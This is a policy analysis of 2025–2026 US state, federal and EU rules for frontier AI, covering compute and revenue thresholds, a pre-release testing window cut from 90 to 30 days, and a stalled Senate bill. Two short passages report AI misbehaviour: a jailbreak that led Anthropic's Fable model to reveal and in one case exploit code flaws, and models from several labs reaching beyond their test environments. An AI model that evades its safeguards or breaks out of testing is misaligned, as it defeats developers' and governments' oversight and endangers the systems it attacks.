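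The main advantage of counting operations is that a company knows in advance whether the rules will cover it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) directs the officials who review its thresholds to aim for definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. A threshold based on operations is simple and can be applied before training, but it is hard to verify because outsiders rarely know how many chips a company used or for how long.

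A threshold set at a fixed number of training operations becomes outdated in two opposite ways. As training methods improve, developers need fewer operations to produce the same dangerous ability, so a model below the threshold may be as dangerous as an older one above it. As companies buy more computing power, models that are no longer among the most capable also pass the threshold. Raising the threshold would exclude more of these models, but it would also exclude more of the dangerous models trained with fewer operations.

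The second problem has already appeared in Europe. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass the European threshold of 10^25 within months. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) cites a count of more than 30 by May from the research group Epoch AI. The American threshold is ten times higher, and a law firm's summary, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, put only a handful of models above it in the summer of 2026. The summary also cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. On these figures, the American threshold will cover about as many models in 2027 as the European one did in spring 2026.

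One company may own several of those models, so the rules affect fewer companies than models. The chairs of the EU's safety chapter had 5 to 15 companies in mind. New York and Illinois must publish lists of the large developers that register with them, which will give official counts.

A developer could avoid the American threshold by stopping at 9 × 10^25 operations. Splitting the training into stages wouldn't avoid it, because the state laws add later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) to the original run. The AI Act's preamble also counts the computing used to generate artificial training data. But none of these laws counts the computing a model uses to answer questions after release, even though using more of it can make the model more capable.

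The EU allows exceptions to its compute threshold. According to Technology's Legal Edge, a provider above 10^25 can argue that its model's capabilities pose no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as test results, training cost and the number of business users. The state laws allow neither exception, which makes them more predictable but easier to avoid.

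### Training cost

SB 1047 and the June version of the RAISE Act covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. SB 1047 valued the computing at average cloud prices when training began, so a company that owned its chips couldn't claim a lower cost.

A cost test exempts universities and small firms that couldn't afford a large compliance staff, and it covers a company that has plenty of investors' money but no product to sell yet. However, as computing gets cheaper, the test can exempt larger models. Suppose a developer pays $600 million for 2 × 10^26 operations, or $3 for every 10^18. At that price, 10^26 operations cost $300 million, so any model that meets the 10^26 compute threshold also meets the $100 million cost threshold. Once the price falls below $1, the cost test starts to exempt some models above 10^26 operations.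 At 50 cents, a developer spends $100 million only when a model reaches 2 × 10^26 operations.

This drift protects small developers from a threshold that would otherwise cover more of them each year. It also exempts increasingly capable models, although nobody has shown that a model becomes safer when its training gets cheaper. A developer close to the threshold also has some room to choose a favorable price estimate, which outsiders would find hard to check.

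### Revenue

SB 53 dropped the cost test and created two tiers. Anyone who uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is a large frontier developer, with many more obligations, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The New York State Senate's amended RAISE Act and the Illinois General Assembly's SB 315, formally the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, use the same two definitions.

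Revenue measures a company's ability to pay for compliance. It is fairly easy to check, at least for listed companies, and a revenue threshold doesn't become outdated as chips improve. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. In SB 53's findings, the legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and may need further legislation.

Affiliates' revenue counts toward the threshold, so a company can't avoid the upper tier by putting its AI lab in a subsidiary with no sales. An investor that doesn't control the lab isn't an affiliate, however, so a start-up can raise billions from a rich technology company and stay in the lower tier. Because the threshold applies to the previous year's revenue, a start-up whose sales pass $500 million in March 2027 becomes a large frontier developer only in January 2028, and it might release several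 models in between.

Developers in the lower tier must publish a short report with each new model, listing facts such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. They must report critical safety incidents and may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. In California and Illinois, they must also respect whistleblower protections. But in all three states, only large frontier developers can be fined for breaking the reporting and disclosure rules. The penalty section of the Illinois bill follows California's on this point. A state might still sue a smaller developer under more general laws, and in California an employee can sue over retaliation.

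### Models distilled from larger ones

Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one to give it similar abilities for much less money. The number of operations used to train the smaller model can therefore badly understate what it can do, so the June version of the RAISE Act covered distilled models separately. According to Lapowsky, the sponsors wanted to reach companies like China's DeepSeek, which had reportedly trained its models this way. The final law omits the clause, and one of her sources complained that it had "let China off the hook".

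The clause would have covered fewer companies than that complaint implies. The June bill's duties applied to large developers, defined as those that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such training. Cooley also lists a minimum of $5 million for a single model. A company that spent only $6 million, all on one distilled model, would meet the $5 million minimum but not the $100 million threshold. DeepSeek would have had duties under the bill only if its total spending was far higher than that.

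The definition would also have been hard to apply. The National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) quotes it as covering any supervised learning technique that gives a smaller model "similar or equivalent capabilities". A company might dispute whether its model's capabilities were similar enough. If it had copied a rival's closed model, it might not know how many operations the rival had used to train it, and so whether the original was a frontier model. Text written by chatbots is common on the web, so a model trained on web text can imitate them to some extent even if its developer never planned to distil one.

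The state laws may also cover companies that fine-tune a downloaded model. They add the computing used in the original training run to that used in the developer's own modifications, so a slightly altered copy of a frontier model could count as a frontier model. But California and New York define a frontier developer by the computing that "the person has used, or intends to use", which suggests that somebody else's training run doesn't count against the person who modifies the model. Illinois's wording is less clear. Cooley advises companies that modify frontier models to check whether the law covers them.

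### Four developers under six texts

Four imaginary companies show how much depends on the choice of threshold.

- Developer A has $2 billion in revenue and a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations.
- Developer B is a start-up with $80 million in revenue that spent $600 million on a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations.
- Developer C distilled a strong model for $6 million. At B's price of $3 for every 10^18 operations, that paid for about 2 × 10^24.
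- Developer D has $5 billion in revenue and a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations.

The table assumes that each company has only the one model, releases it in the EU and all three states, and pays B's price for computing. It shows the duties in 2028, when the last of Illinois's rules take effect, and treats the two abandoned texts as if they had become law.

| Text | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
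| SB 1047 | All duties | All duties | None | None |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | All duties | All duties | None | None |
| SB 53 | Safety framework, risk summaries, incident reports within 15 days | Short report, incident reports within 15 days | None | None |
| RAISE Act, final | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours; registration and fees | Short report, incident reports within 72 hours | None | None |
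| SB 315 | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Short report, incident reports within 72 hours | None | None |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose and systemic-risk duties | General-purpose and systemic-risk duties | General-purpose duties only | General-purpose and systemic-risk duties |

B gained most from the switch from cost to revenue. Under the June version of the RAISE Act, it would have faced the release ban and a fine of up to $10 million for a first violation, an eighth of its yearly revenue. Under the final version, it must submit a short report and give prompt notice of incidents, but the law provides no fine for failing to do either. In the EU, B has the same duties as A. The maximum fine there is €15 million or 3% of yearly revenue, whichever is higher. For B, that is €15 million, roughly a fifth of its revenue.

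The revenue threshold exempts B from the framework and the audit, but B must still report incidents promptly. The cost of doing so is fixed because B needs the same weekend staff as A, but B has far less income to pay them.

D, by contrast, is the richest of the four but has no duties under the state laws, while in the EU it must meet every duty and could be fined up to $150 million. Real models also fall between the EU and state compute thresholds. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open model of 2024, took 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

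None of the American texts covers C, not even the one with a clause written for companies like it. In the EU, C has the ordinary duties of a provider of general-purpose models, but it can skip most of the documentation if it releases its model under a free and open-source licence and meets the other conditions. The Commission could still designate the model as a systemic risk, which would add the safety duties and end that exemption.

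Several summaries misstate these laws. The National Law Review's article said that the amended RAISE Act would keep the $100 million cost test and the distillation clause alongside the new revenue test. The statute contains neither provision, but the article appeared on 2 January 2026, four days before legislators introduced the amendment. If D distilled a frontier model, the article's version of the law would cover it, but the actual law would not. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the computing threshold among the amendment's additions, but the June bill already had it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes both tiers correctly and notes that distilled models are not covered.

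Illinois's law is also easy to misread. B has duties under it even though B isn't large, and A doesn't have to publish a safety framework under it until 1 January 2028, though MeriTalk SLG reported that the law applies to large frontier developers and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### Who wanted which threshold

The clearest record of a threshold changing under pressure is *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing that September. The committee had earlier approved the bill 10–0 with a revenue threshold of $100 million. Legislators then raised the threshold to $500 million, removed models below 10^26 operations from the bill and reduced what smaller frontier developers had to report "to address opposition concerns". They also dropped a requirement for independent audits. This is a partial case of breakdown. The bill's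 supporters narrowed it themselves, but they did so to reduce opposition, and nothing suggests that they had changed their own view of the cost of complying.

The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless legislators amended it. The analysis doesn't identify who asked for the higher revenue threshold, which directly benefited companies earning between $100 million and $500 million. The largest members of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, such as Google, earn many times more than $500 million, so if the association pressed for the change, it was not to protect them from the law.

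Anthropic supported SB 53 although its revenue put it in the upper tier. Tech Jacks Solutions reports, again second-hand, that OpenAI and Anthropic also supported SB 315, while TechNet opposed it. The leading labs may have backed these laws because complying adds little to their costs. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. This seems likelier than the site's suggestion that leading labs have reasons to back rules that burden smaller competitors, because these laws exempt smaller competitors from the expensive duties.

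Investors had more to gain from the revenue threshold. Venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz put money into companies that, like B, may spend heavily for years before they earn much. Andreessen Horowitz's opposition to the June version of the RAISE Act therefore matched its financial interest, but there is no record that it asked for a revenue test. The political fund it backed argued publicly that laws like New York's would "open the door for China", though it was the June version that had a clause meant for Chinese developers.

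In the earlier fight over SB 1047, companies' positions did not always depend on whether the bill would cover them. Meta, which let anyone download its models, opposed it, partly because a developer can't control what others do with a model it has published. Many start-ups also opposed it, although hardly any of them could have spent $100 million on training. They built products on other companies' open models and feared losing access to them, a risk that no threshold would have removed. Elon Musk supported the bill even though his company, xAI, was preparing to train models that it would have covered.

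The safety and advocacy groups that sponsored SB 53, including Encode Justice and the Secure AI Project, would pay none of the compliance costs. They kept backing the bill after the threshold rose, so they evidently preferred a law that covered only a few rich developers to no law. Wide coverage was the easiest thing for them to give up, because most of the companies they worried about most were above both the old and new thresholds.

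Newsom's position is the hardest to reconcile with the law he signed in 2025. In his veto message, he complained that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove "equally or even more dangerous". The experts he then appointed warned against relying on a single measure and wanted officials to be able to change the measures as well as the threshold values. Yet the 2025 law kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and reserved its main duties for companies with large revenues. SB 1047, by contrast, would have applied to B in full.

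High thresholds may have helped legislators pass stricter duties. SB 315, with its $500 million threshold, requires the independent audits that California dropped, and it passed the Illinois House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5. But the main frontier developers are based elsewhere, so few Illinois legislators had to worry about a local employer. In California, where many of those developers are based, the Senate approved the final SB 53 29–8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). It had passed an earlier version 37–0.

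### Who can change the numbers

If regulators can change the threshold, a company that is exempt today may face compliance costs next year. SB 1047 would have let a new state board update the bill's coverage by regulation. An earlier draft of SB 53 gave a similar power to the attorney general, but legislators removed it in the same round of amendments that raised the revenue threshold. Under the final law, the state's Department of Technology only recommends changes to the legislature, by 1 January 2027 and annually after that. New York's new office must include any recommended updates in its first annual report in 2028, and Illinois's agency must do so in 2029.

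In the EU, the Commission can change the computing threshold without legislators amending the Act. Article 51, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, requires it to amend the thresholds when technical progress makes this necessary. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February that an internal Commission note made reviewing the computing threshold a priority for the year but postponed work on the other criteria for systemic risk. By April, according to Bertuzzi, experts and national governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. Raising it to 10^26 would free D from systemic-risk duties but not B, which has about a sixtieth of D's revenue.

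## The government testing window cut from 90 days to 30

A testing window is the period before a new model's release when a government may examine it. In May 2026 the White House drafted an executive order with a voluntary window of up to 90 days. President Trump cancelled the signing, and 12 days later he signed an order that allowed up to 30 days and changed very little else in the text.

### How testing won support in the White House

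In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability. Earlier models could find software flaws but struggled to tell whether an attacker could exploit them. Mythos could combine several unknown flaws into an attack, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback* (2026), and Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws. The company kept Mythos from the public and gave it to selected firms so they could repair their own systems.

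Until then the administration had opposed this kind of oversight. On his first day back in office Trump revoked President Biden's AI order, which had required developers to share safety test results. The Pentagon had also blacklisted Anthropic earlier in 2026, in a dispute over military uses of its models. Anthropic's restraint contained the danger only briefly, because within weeks OpenAI had GPT-5.5, which was almost as capable as Mythos in tests by OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute, Kahn reported. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) described the labs as cooperating with the White House partly to avoid harsher measures.

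### Whether the first draft was compulsory

In early May officials were considering a compulsory review, the New York Times reported (cited in Free Malaysia Today, *White House weighs vetting AI models before public release*, 2026). On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the president's top economic adviser, said that developers should release such models only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked him on social media. By 19 May, when the White House began briefing industry on the order, the latest draft asked only for a voluntary review (Wendler, Nickel and colleagues, *Trump's big AI order could land as soon as Thursday*, 2026).

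Later accounts made this less clear. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* described the cancelled version as having "stricter requirements". One of its sources credited David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, with securing a voluntary framework when others wanted a mandatory one.

Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the leaked draft in full. Its terms were voluntary, and it barred anyone from reading its section on frontier models as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The signed order contains the same sentence. Sacks therefore can't have won either point between the cancellation and the signing, though he may have won them earlier in May. It remains unclear whether officials ever wrote a compulsory version or only discussed one.

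### The cancelled signing

On Wednesday 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a ceremony the next afternoon. Officials thought Sacks supported the order, but that night he began to warn that a later government could make the voluntary review compulsory, according to an AFP report in The Jakarta Post. He called Trump the next morning. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already on their way. Trump told reporters that the order might get in the way of America's lead over China.

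The length of the window was only one of several complaints.

- The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies both wanted to run the tests.
- A source in the industry asked Axios why the Treasury would lead the work of finding and fixing security flaws.
- The same source doubted whether a company could share a model with allied governments during the 90 days. If it couldn't, tests by Britain's institute would have to wait until the American ones were over, and the total delay would be longer.
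- Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and OpenAI's Sam Altman had all said they couldn't attend, which reportedly contributed to Trump's decision.

Trump discussed the order with Sacks and White House staff on Monday 1 June and signed it in private the next day. The lobbying firm BGR compared the two texts in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) and found two notable differences: the window fell from 90 days to 30, and the agencies had to consult the commerce secretary instead of going directly to the head of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. The Treasury kept its role, and the new text added nothing about allies or what a later government might do. With so few changes, either the 60-day cut mattered a great deal or the objections in May had little to do with the text. Sean Cooksey, a BGR director who used to be Vice President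 Vance's counsel, called the result a minor win for the industry but thought Sacks had lost overall.

### Which companies backed the order

OpenAI and Anthropic had indicated they favoured the voluntary system, according to Kahn. Neither Google nor Microsoft seems to have taken a public position on the draft. The companies that asked for about 14 days remain unnamed.

People familiar with the matter told Semafor that the push from Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks succeeded because it appealed to officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office (*Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order*). But Musk says he spoke to Trump only after the president had declined to sign the order, and Meta says the same of Zuckerberg.

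Some of Trump's supporters wanted more than the draft offered. That week Steve Bannon, his former adviser, and more than 60 others urged him to have powerful models tested and approved before release.

Agreement broke down only partly in this case. The window shrank from 90 days to 30, but the two developers whose positions are best documented had supported 90 days.

### What the order set up

Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), national security agencies first develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measure how well a model can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for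 up to 30 days. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners", who get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, such as banks and hospitals.

The 30 days end when the model goes to those partners, though some summaries, such as King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, describe the period as 30 days before public release. The order sets no limit on the partner stage, so a company that gave the government 30 days and its partners another 30 would release the model to the public after 60. A company may also give the government only a week, or no time at all, since the order has no penalty for not taking part.

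The order covers models based only on their hacking ability. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside it, although CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, could still examine the model under its own agreements with developers. Because the benchmark is classified, a developer can't work out whether its model is covered, as it can under a law based on the number of training operations. It has to ask the NSA, which both sets the standard and applies it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticised this arrangement because no outside expert can catch a mistake.

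### What the government did after the signing

The bar on licensing applies only to how officials may read the order's own section on frontier models, not to powers the government holds under other laws. On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to place export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and the newly launched Fable 5. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had to cut off foreign nationals, including its own employees. The company suspended access to both models.

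The grounds for the controls were a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. It had led Fable to point out security flaws in code and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports that the department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for flaws in its own security, report malicious use and coordinate future launches with the government.

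The government requested milder limits on OpenAI's GPT-5.6. They began on 26 June, and the company got clearance for a broad launch 12 days later, on 8 July.

The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, called the programme "voluntary" in name only. That goes too far as a description of the order, because neither restriction came from the 30-day window, and the framework for running it didn't yet exist. But any company deciding whether to volunteer a model had just watched the government take a competitor's model off the market. Sacks had feared that a future administration would make the reviews compulsory, and within a month the current administration was deciding when two companies could release their models.

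The companies objected less to government involvement than to not knowing what form it would take. Anthropic called for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to win approval. A developer can plan for a 30-day delay more easily than for a restriction of unknown length that might come after launch, even if the restriction turns out to be shorter.

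The framework has done little to remove this uncertainty for companies outside the largest labs. Officials finished it by the 1 August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials went through it with a select group of companies on 4 August but had no plans to publish it. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026), the public and much of the industry still didn't know the thresholds or who the trusted partners were.

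The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders couldn't tell which models it covers. There is also no public record of how many models have gone through it or how many of the 30 days the government used. In *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, Semafor expected it to resemble the evaluations already under way. If so, it may have changed little for the companies taking part.

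### What a window costs

A developer that holds back a finished model loses some of its advantage while rivals improve. One way to estimate the loss is to look at how quickly a given level of performance gets cheaper. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If it falls steadily, the share of the price that disappears in *t* days is

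1 − 13^(−*t*/365).

| Window | Fall in the price of the same score | Later price of work that cost $10 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 9% | $9.06 |
| 30 days | 19% | $8.10 |
| 90 days | 47% | $5.31 |

A developer that waits 90 days therefore launches when the performance it offers is worth roughly half as much. Cutting the window to 30 days avoids 28 percentage points of that fall, and cutting it to 14 would have avoided another 10. The 45 days of access in a later Senate bill would mean a 27% fall. On these numbers, the industry's complaint about 90 days was reasonable, and the cut to 30 gave it most of what it wanted.

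But a falling price is an imperfect measure of a lost lead. The developer of the best model earns money from work that no rival's model can do at any price, so its earnings depend on how long it stays ahead. If it is six weeks ahead of a rival that doesn't take part in testing, a 14-day window uses up a third of the lead, a 30-day window uses up about 70%, and a 90-day window leaves it nearly seven weeks behind. If the rival waits just as long, the lead doesn't change.

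The calculation probably overstates the loss in some ways. During the window, a developer can make its model cheaper to run, use it for its own research and do its own safety tests. If those tests would have taken three weeks anyway, a 30-day window that starts at the same time adds only nine days, and the loss falls from 19% to 6%.

The delays also don't have to accumulate from one model to the next. A company that finishes a model every four months and holds each one for 30 days still releases one every four months, each a month late. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the 90-day draft, acknowledged that others might see a "compounding cost" in slowing American development. The delays would compound only if waiting also slowed work on the next model, for instance because the company needed revenue from the current one to pay for it.

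In other ways the calculation understates the cost. The 13-fold figure is an average, and some prices fall much faster. In Epoch's example, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. At that rate, at least 80-fold a year, the price would fall by about two thirds in 90 days. The calculation also leaves out customers who sign a long contract with a rival in the meantime, and everyone who would have benefited from the model sooner. OpenAI raised the delay to users in the case of GPT-5.6, noting that security teams were among those who had to wait.

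### How long testing takes

Neither CAISI nor the NSA appears to have published an estimate of how many days a useful test requires, so the evidence is indirect.

By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 pre-release evaluations of models, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. That is about two a month if the count starts with the first testing agreements in August 2024. Companies were releasing models at the same rate in the three months that Frazier and Rozenshtein cite, so CAISI could apparently keep up with the number of models, though the total doesn't measure how thorough the evaluations were.

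The new tests were supposed to go deeper. A former federal official told CyberScoop that companies had largely guided officials through a model in the past and explained what they expected it to do (*Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*). Now the agencies felt ready to examine models themselves, which presumably requires more work on each one. Independent checks would add to that work, though the Federation of American Scientists thinks the extra time would be manageable if the government used research centres that already have secure facilities and defence contracts.

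CAISI tested Fable's new safety filter before the summer's restrictions ended, so the test took at most 18 days. But checking one safeguard against a known problem is much easier than finding out what an unfamiliar model can do.

If the number of testers is fixed, a longer window doesn't give them more time for each model. An agency with ten testers that receives six models every 90 days has 900 working days to share among them, or 150 each, whether the window is 90 days or 30. With a 90-day window, it would usually have six models on hand and fewer than two people on each. With a 30-day window, it would have two models and five people on each. It would start to run short only if the window fell to 14 days, because ten people can do no more than 140 days' work in that time. In practice, models arrive in bunches, and a longer window helps spread out the work. Hiring more testers would still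 improve the tests more than adding days would, but the government may be losing staff instead. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, spoke of a "talent exodus" in Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026).

Extra days help most with work that adding people can't speed up. A software company needs time to confirm a flaw that a model has found, write a patch and get its customers to install it. Under the signed order, much of this can happen after the government's 30 days, while trusted partners have the model but the public doesn't. Cutting the window by 60 days may therefore have weakened security less than it seems, as long as companies don't rush the partner stage.

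## The White House accord and the stalled Senate bill

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. The same day, two of the three senators leading talks on a binding safety law confirmed that they had no deal, and one of them, Ted Cruz, blocked a different AI safety bill on the Senate floor.

Both efforts followed a summer in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached beyond their test environments, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development of the most capable models. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI backed the call, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 55% of Americans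 also said slowing AI development would be good, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

Congress also seemed ready to act. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill as early as the following week.

### What the Senate draft contained

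Three senators ran the talks: Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee; John Thune, the Republican majority leader; and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. They published no text. Reuters pieced together the terms from two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person close to the talks. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) summarised the Reuters report.

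The draft had three main parts.

- A duty of care. Developers of the most capable models would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks.
- A power to block. The government could stop the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.
- Preemption, which means that a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. The bill would override state AI laws.

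The duty of care and the power to block resemble provisions that states had recently abandoned. Colorado dropped its general duty of care in May 2026, though that duty concerned discrimination. New York's governor had removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The Senate draft would have let federal officials block a release themselves, whereas New York's attorney general would have had to ask a judge.

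The right to sue would have given companies limited protection against delay. A developer may lead its rivals by only a few weeks, and a federal lawsuit can easily take longer. A company could therefore win in court and still lose most of what the model was worth. The negotiators hadn't settled how much power the government would have, so a company that supported the draft in September couldn't yet know what it would cost.

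### Preemption as a bargaining point

Developers wanted preemption because it would replace several sets of state rules with one. OpenAI's Chris Lehane had argued for a single federal standard even while welcoming New York's law.

In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99–1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The moratorium, which Cruz had championed, would have held back state regulation without replacing it with federal safety rules. Under the 2026 draft, companies would accept a federal duty of care and a power to block, and in return they would no longer have to follow the states' rules.

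Suppose that complying with the federal law costs a large developer $15 million a year and complying with state laws costs it $8 million. The bill then raises the developer's annual costs by $7 million if it preempts the state laws and by $15 million if it doesn't. A start-up that spends almost nothing complying with state laws saves almost nothing from preemption, so accepting federal rules in exchange for preemption mainly appeals to companies that the states already regulate heavily.

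The exchange should also appeal more to those companies in 2028 than it did in September 2026, because preemption would free them from more state requirements. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect in January 2027, and Illinois's compulsory audits begin a year later.

Those savings would mean losing rules that supporters of the state laws want to keep. New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and Illinois's yearly audit would both be at risk unless the federal law contained something equivalent. A preemption clause limited to catastrophic risk would affect a handful of state laws, but one covering all state AI laws could also remove rules on chatbots and automated decisions, and draw opposition from people who don't object to the safety provisions.

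### How the talks stalled

The talks were in trouble almost as soon as reports of momentum appeared. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far the law should go and reported that Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, had raised concerns publicly on 9 September. Klobuchar was negotiating for the Democrats, so a deal between her and Cruz would not necessarily have won Cantwell's support in the committee.

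According to Stan, the main fight was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar said that any agreement had to require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. The choice of tester affects several of the burdens of complying. Government testers see a company's secrets and can delay it if they have too few staff. A private tester may be faster, but officials have less reason to trust the result if the company chooses and pays the tester. A government that relies on someone else's tests may also find it harder to defend in court a decision to block a model.

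Time was also short. Cruz had already cancelled one markup, a session in which a committee amends a bill and votes on it, because he wanted to work on child safety first. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that by 16 September there was almost no chance of passing anything before the 3 November elections. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wanted to quickly pass a narrower bill that would require an AI "kill switch" controlled by the companies rather than the government. He thought a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the elections and probably after them.

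On 29 September Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that the committee wouldn't act before the elections. "I'm frustrated by that," Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Their story appeared hours before the White House signing, so the accord can't have caused the standstill. The prospect of a White House deal may still have made senators less willing to compromise.

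The stalled talks don't qualify as a breakdown of agreement under the three conditions used for the other cases. The senators had agreed that they wanted a law, but they were still drafting it, and nobody had voted for a particular measure and then withdrawn support. Cost may have mattered, since arguments about how far a law should go are partly about the burden of complying, but disagreement about the government's role would explain the standstill equally well. President Trump's opposition to federal AI legislation also gave Republicans a reason to hesitate that was unrelated to the draft's details.

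### The Warner bill

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Intelligence Committee, tried a quicker route for his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. The bill provided for 45 days of government access to a model before release, 50% longer than the voluntary window in the June executive order. On 29 September he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips debate and fails if a single senator objects. Cruz objected, according to Warner's office. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reported that Warner would keep trying.

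Cruz had a reason to object regardless of what he thought of the 45 days. He was negotiating a competing bill through the committee he chairs, and Warner's request would have bypassed both. Passing Warner's bill first would also have weakened Cruz's position in the talks, because Democrats would already have had a testing law and less need to offer preemption in return. These reasons are inferred from his position and may not have been his actual ones. But a single objection under this procedure is poor evidence that 45 days was too expensive, since a senator can block a bill this way for any reason.

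### The accord's four commitments

That afternoon, after a closed lunch with the executives, Trump announced the accord, formally titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". He later posted it on his social media site. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) carried most of the text, in which each company commits to four layers of control.

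1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing.
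4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the teams and auditors.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. The text contained no dates, thresholds or penalties, and none of the four layers required a company to send anything to the government. Trump called the accord "morally binding". House Speaker Mike Johnson described it as "a statement of principles", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026).

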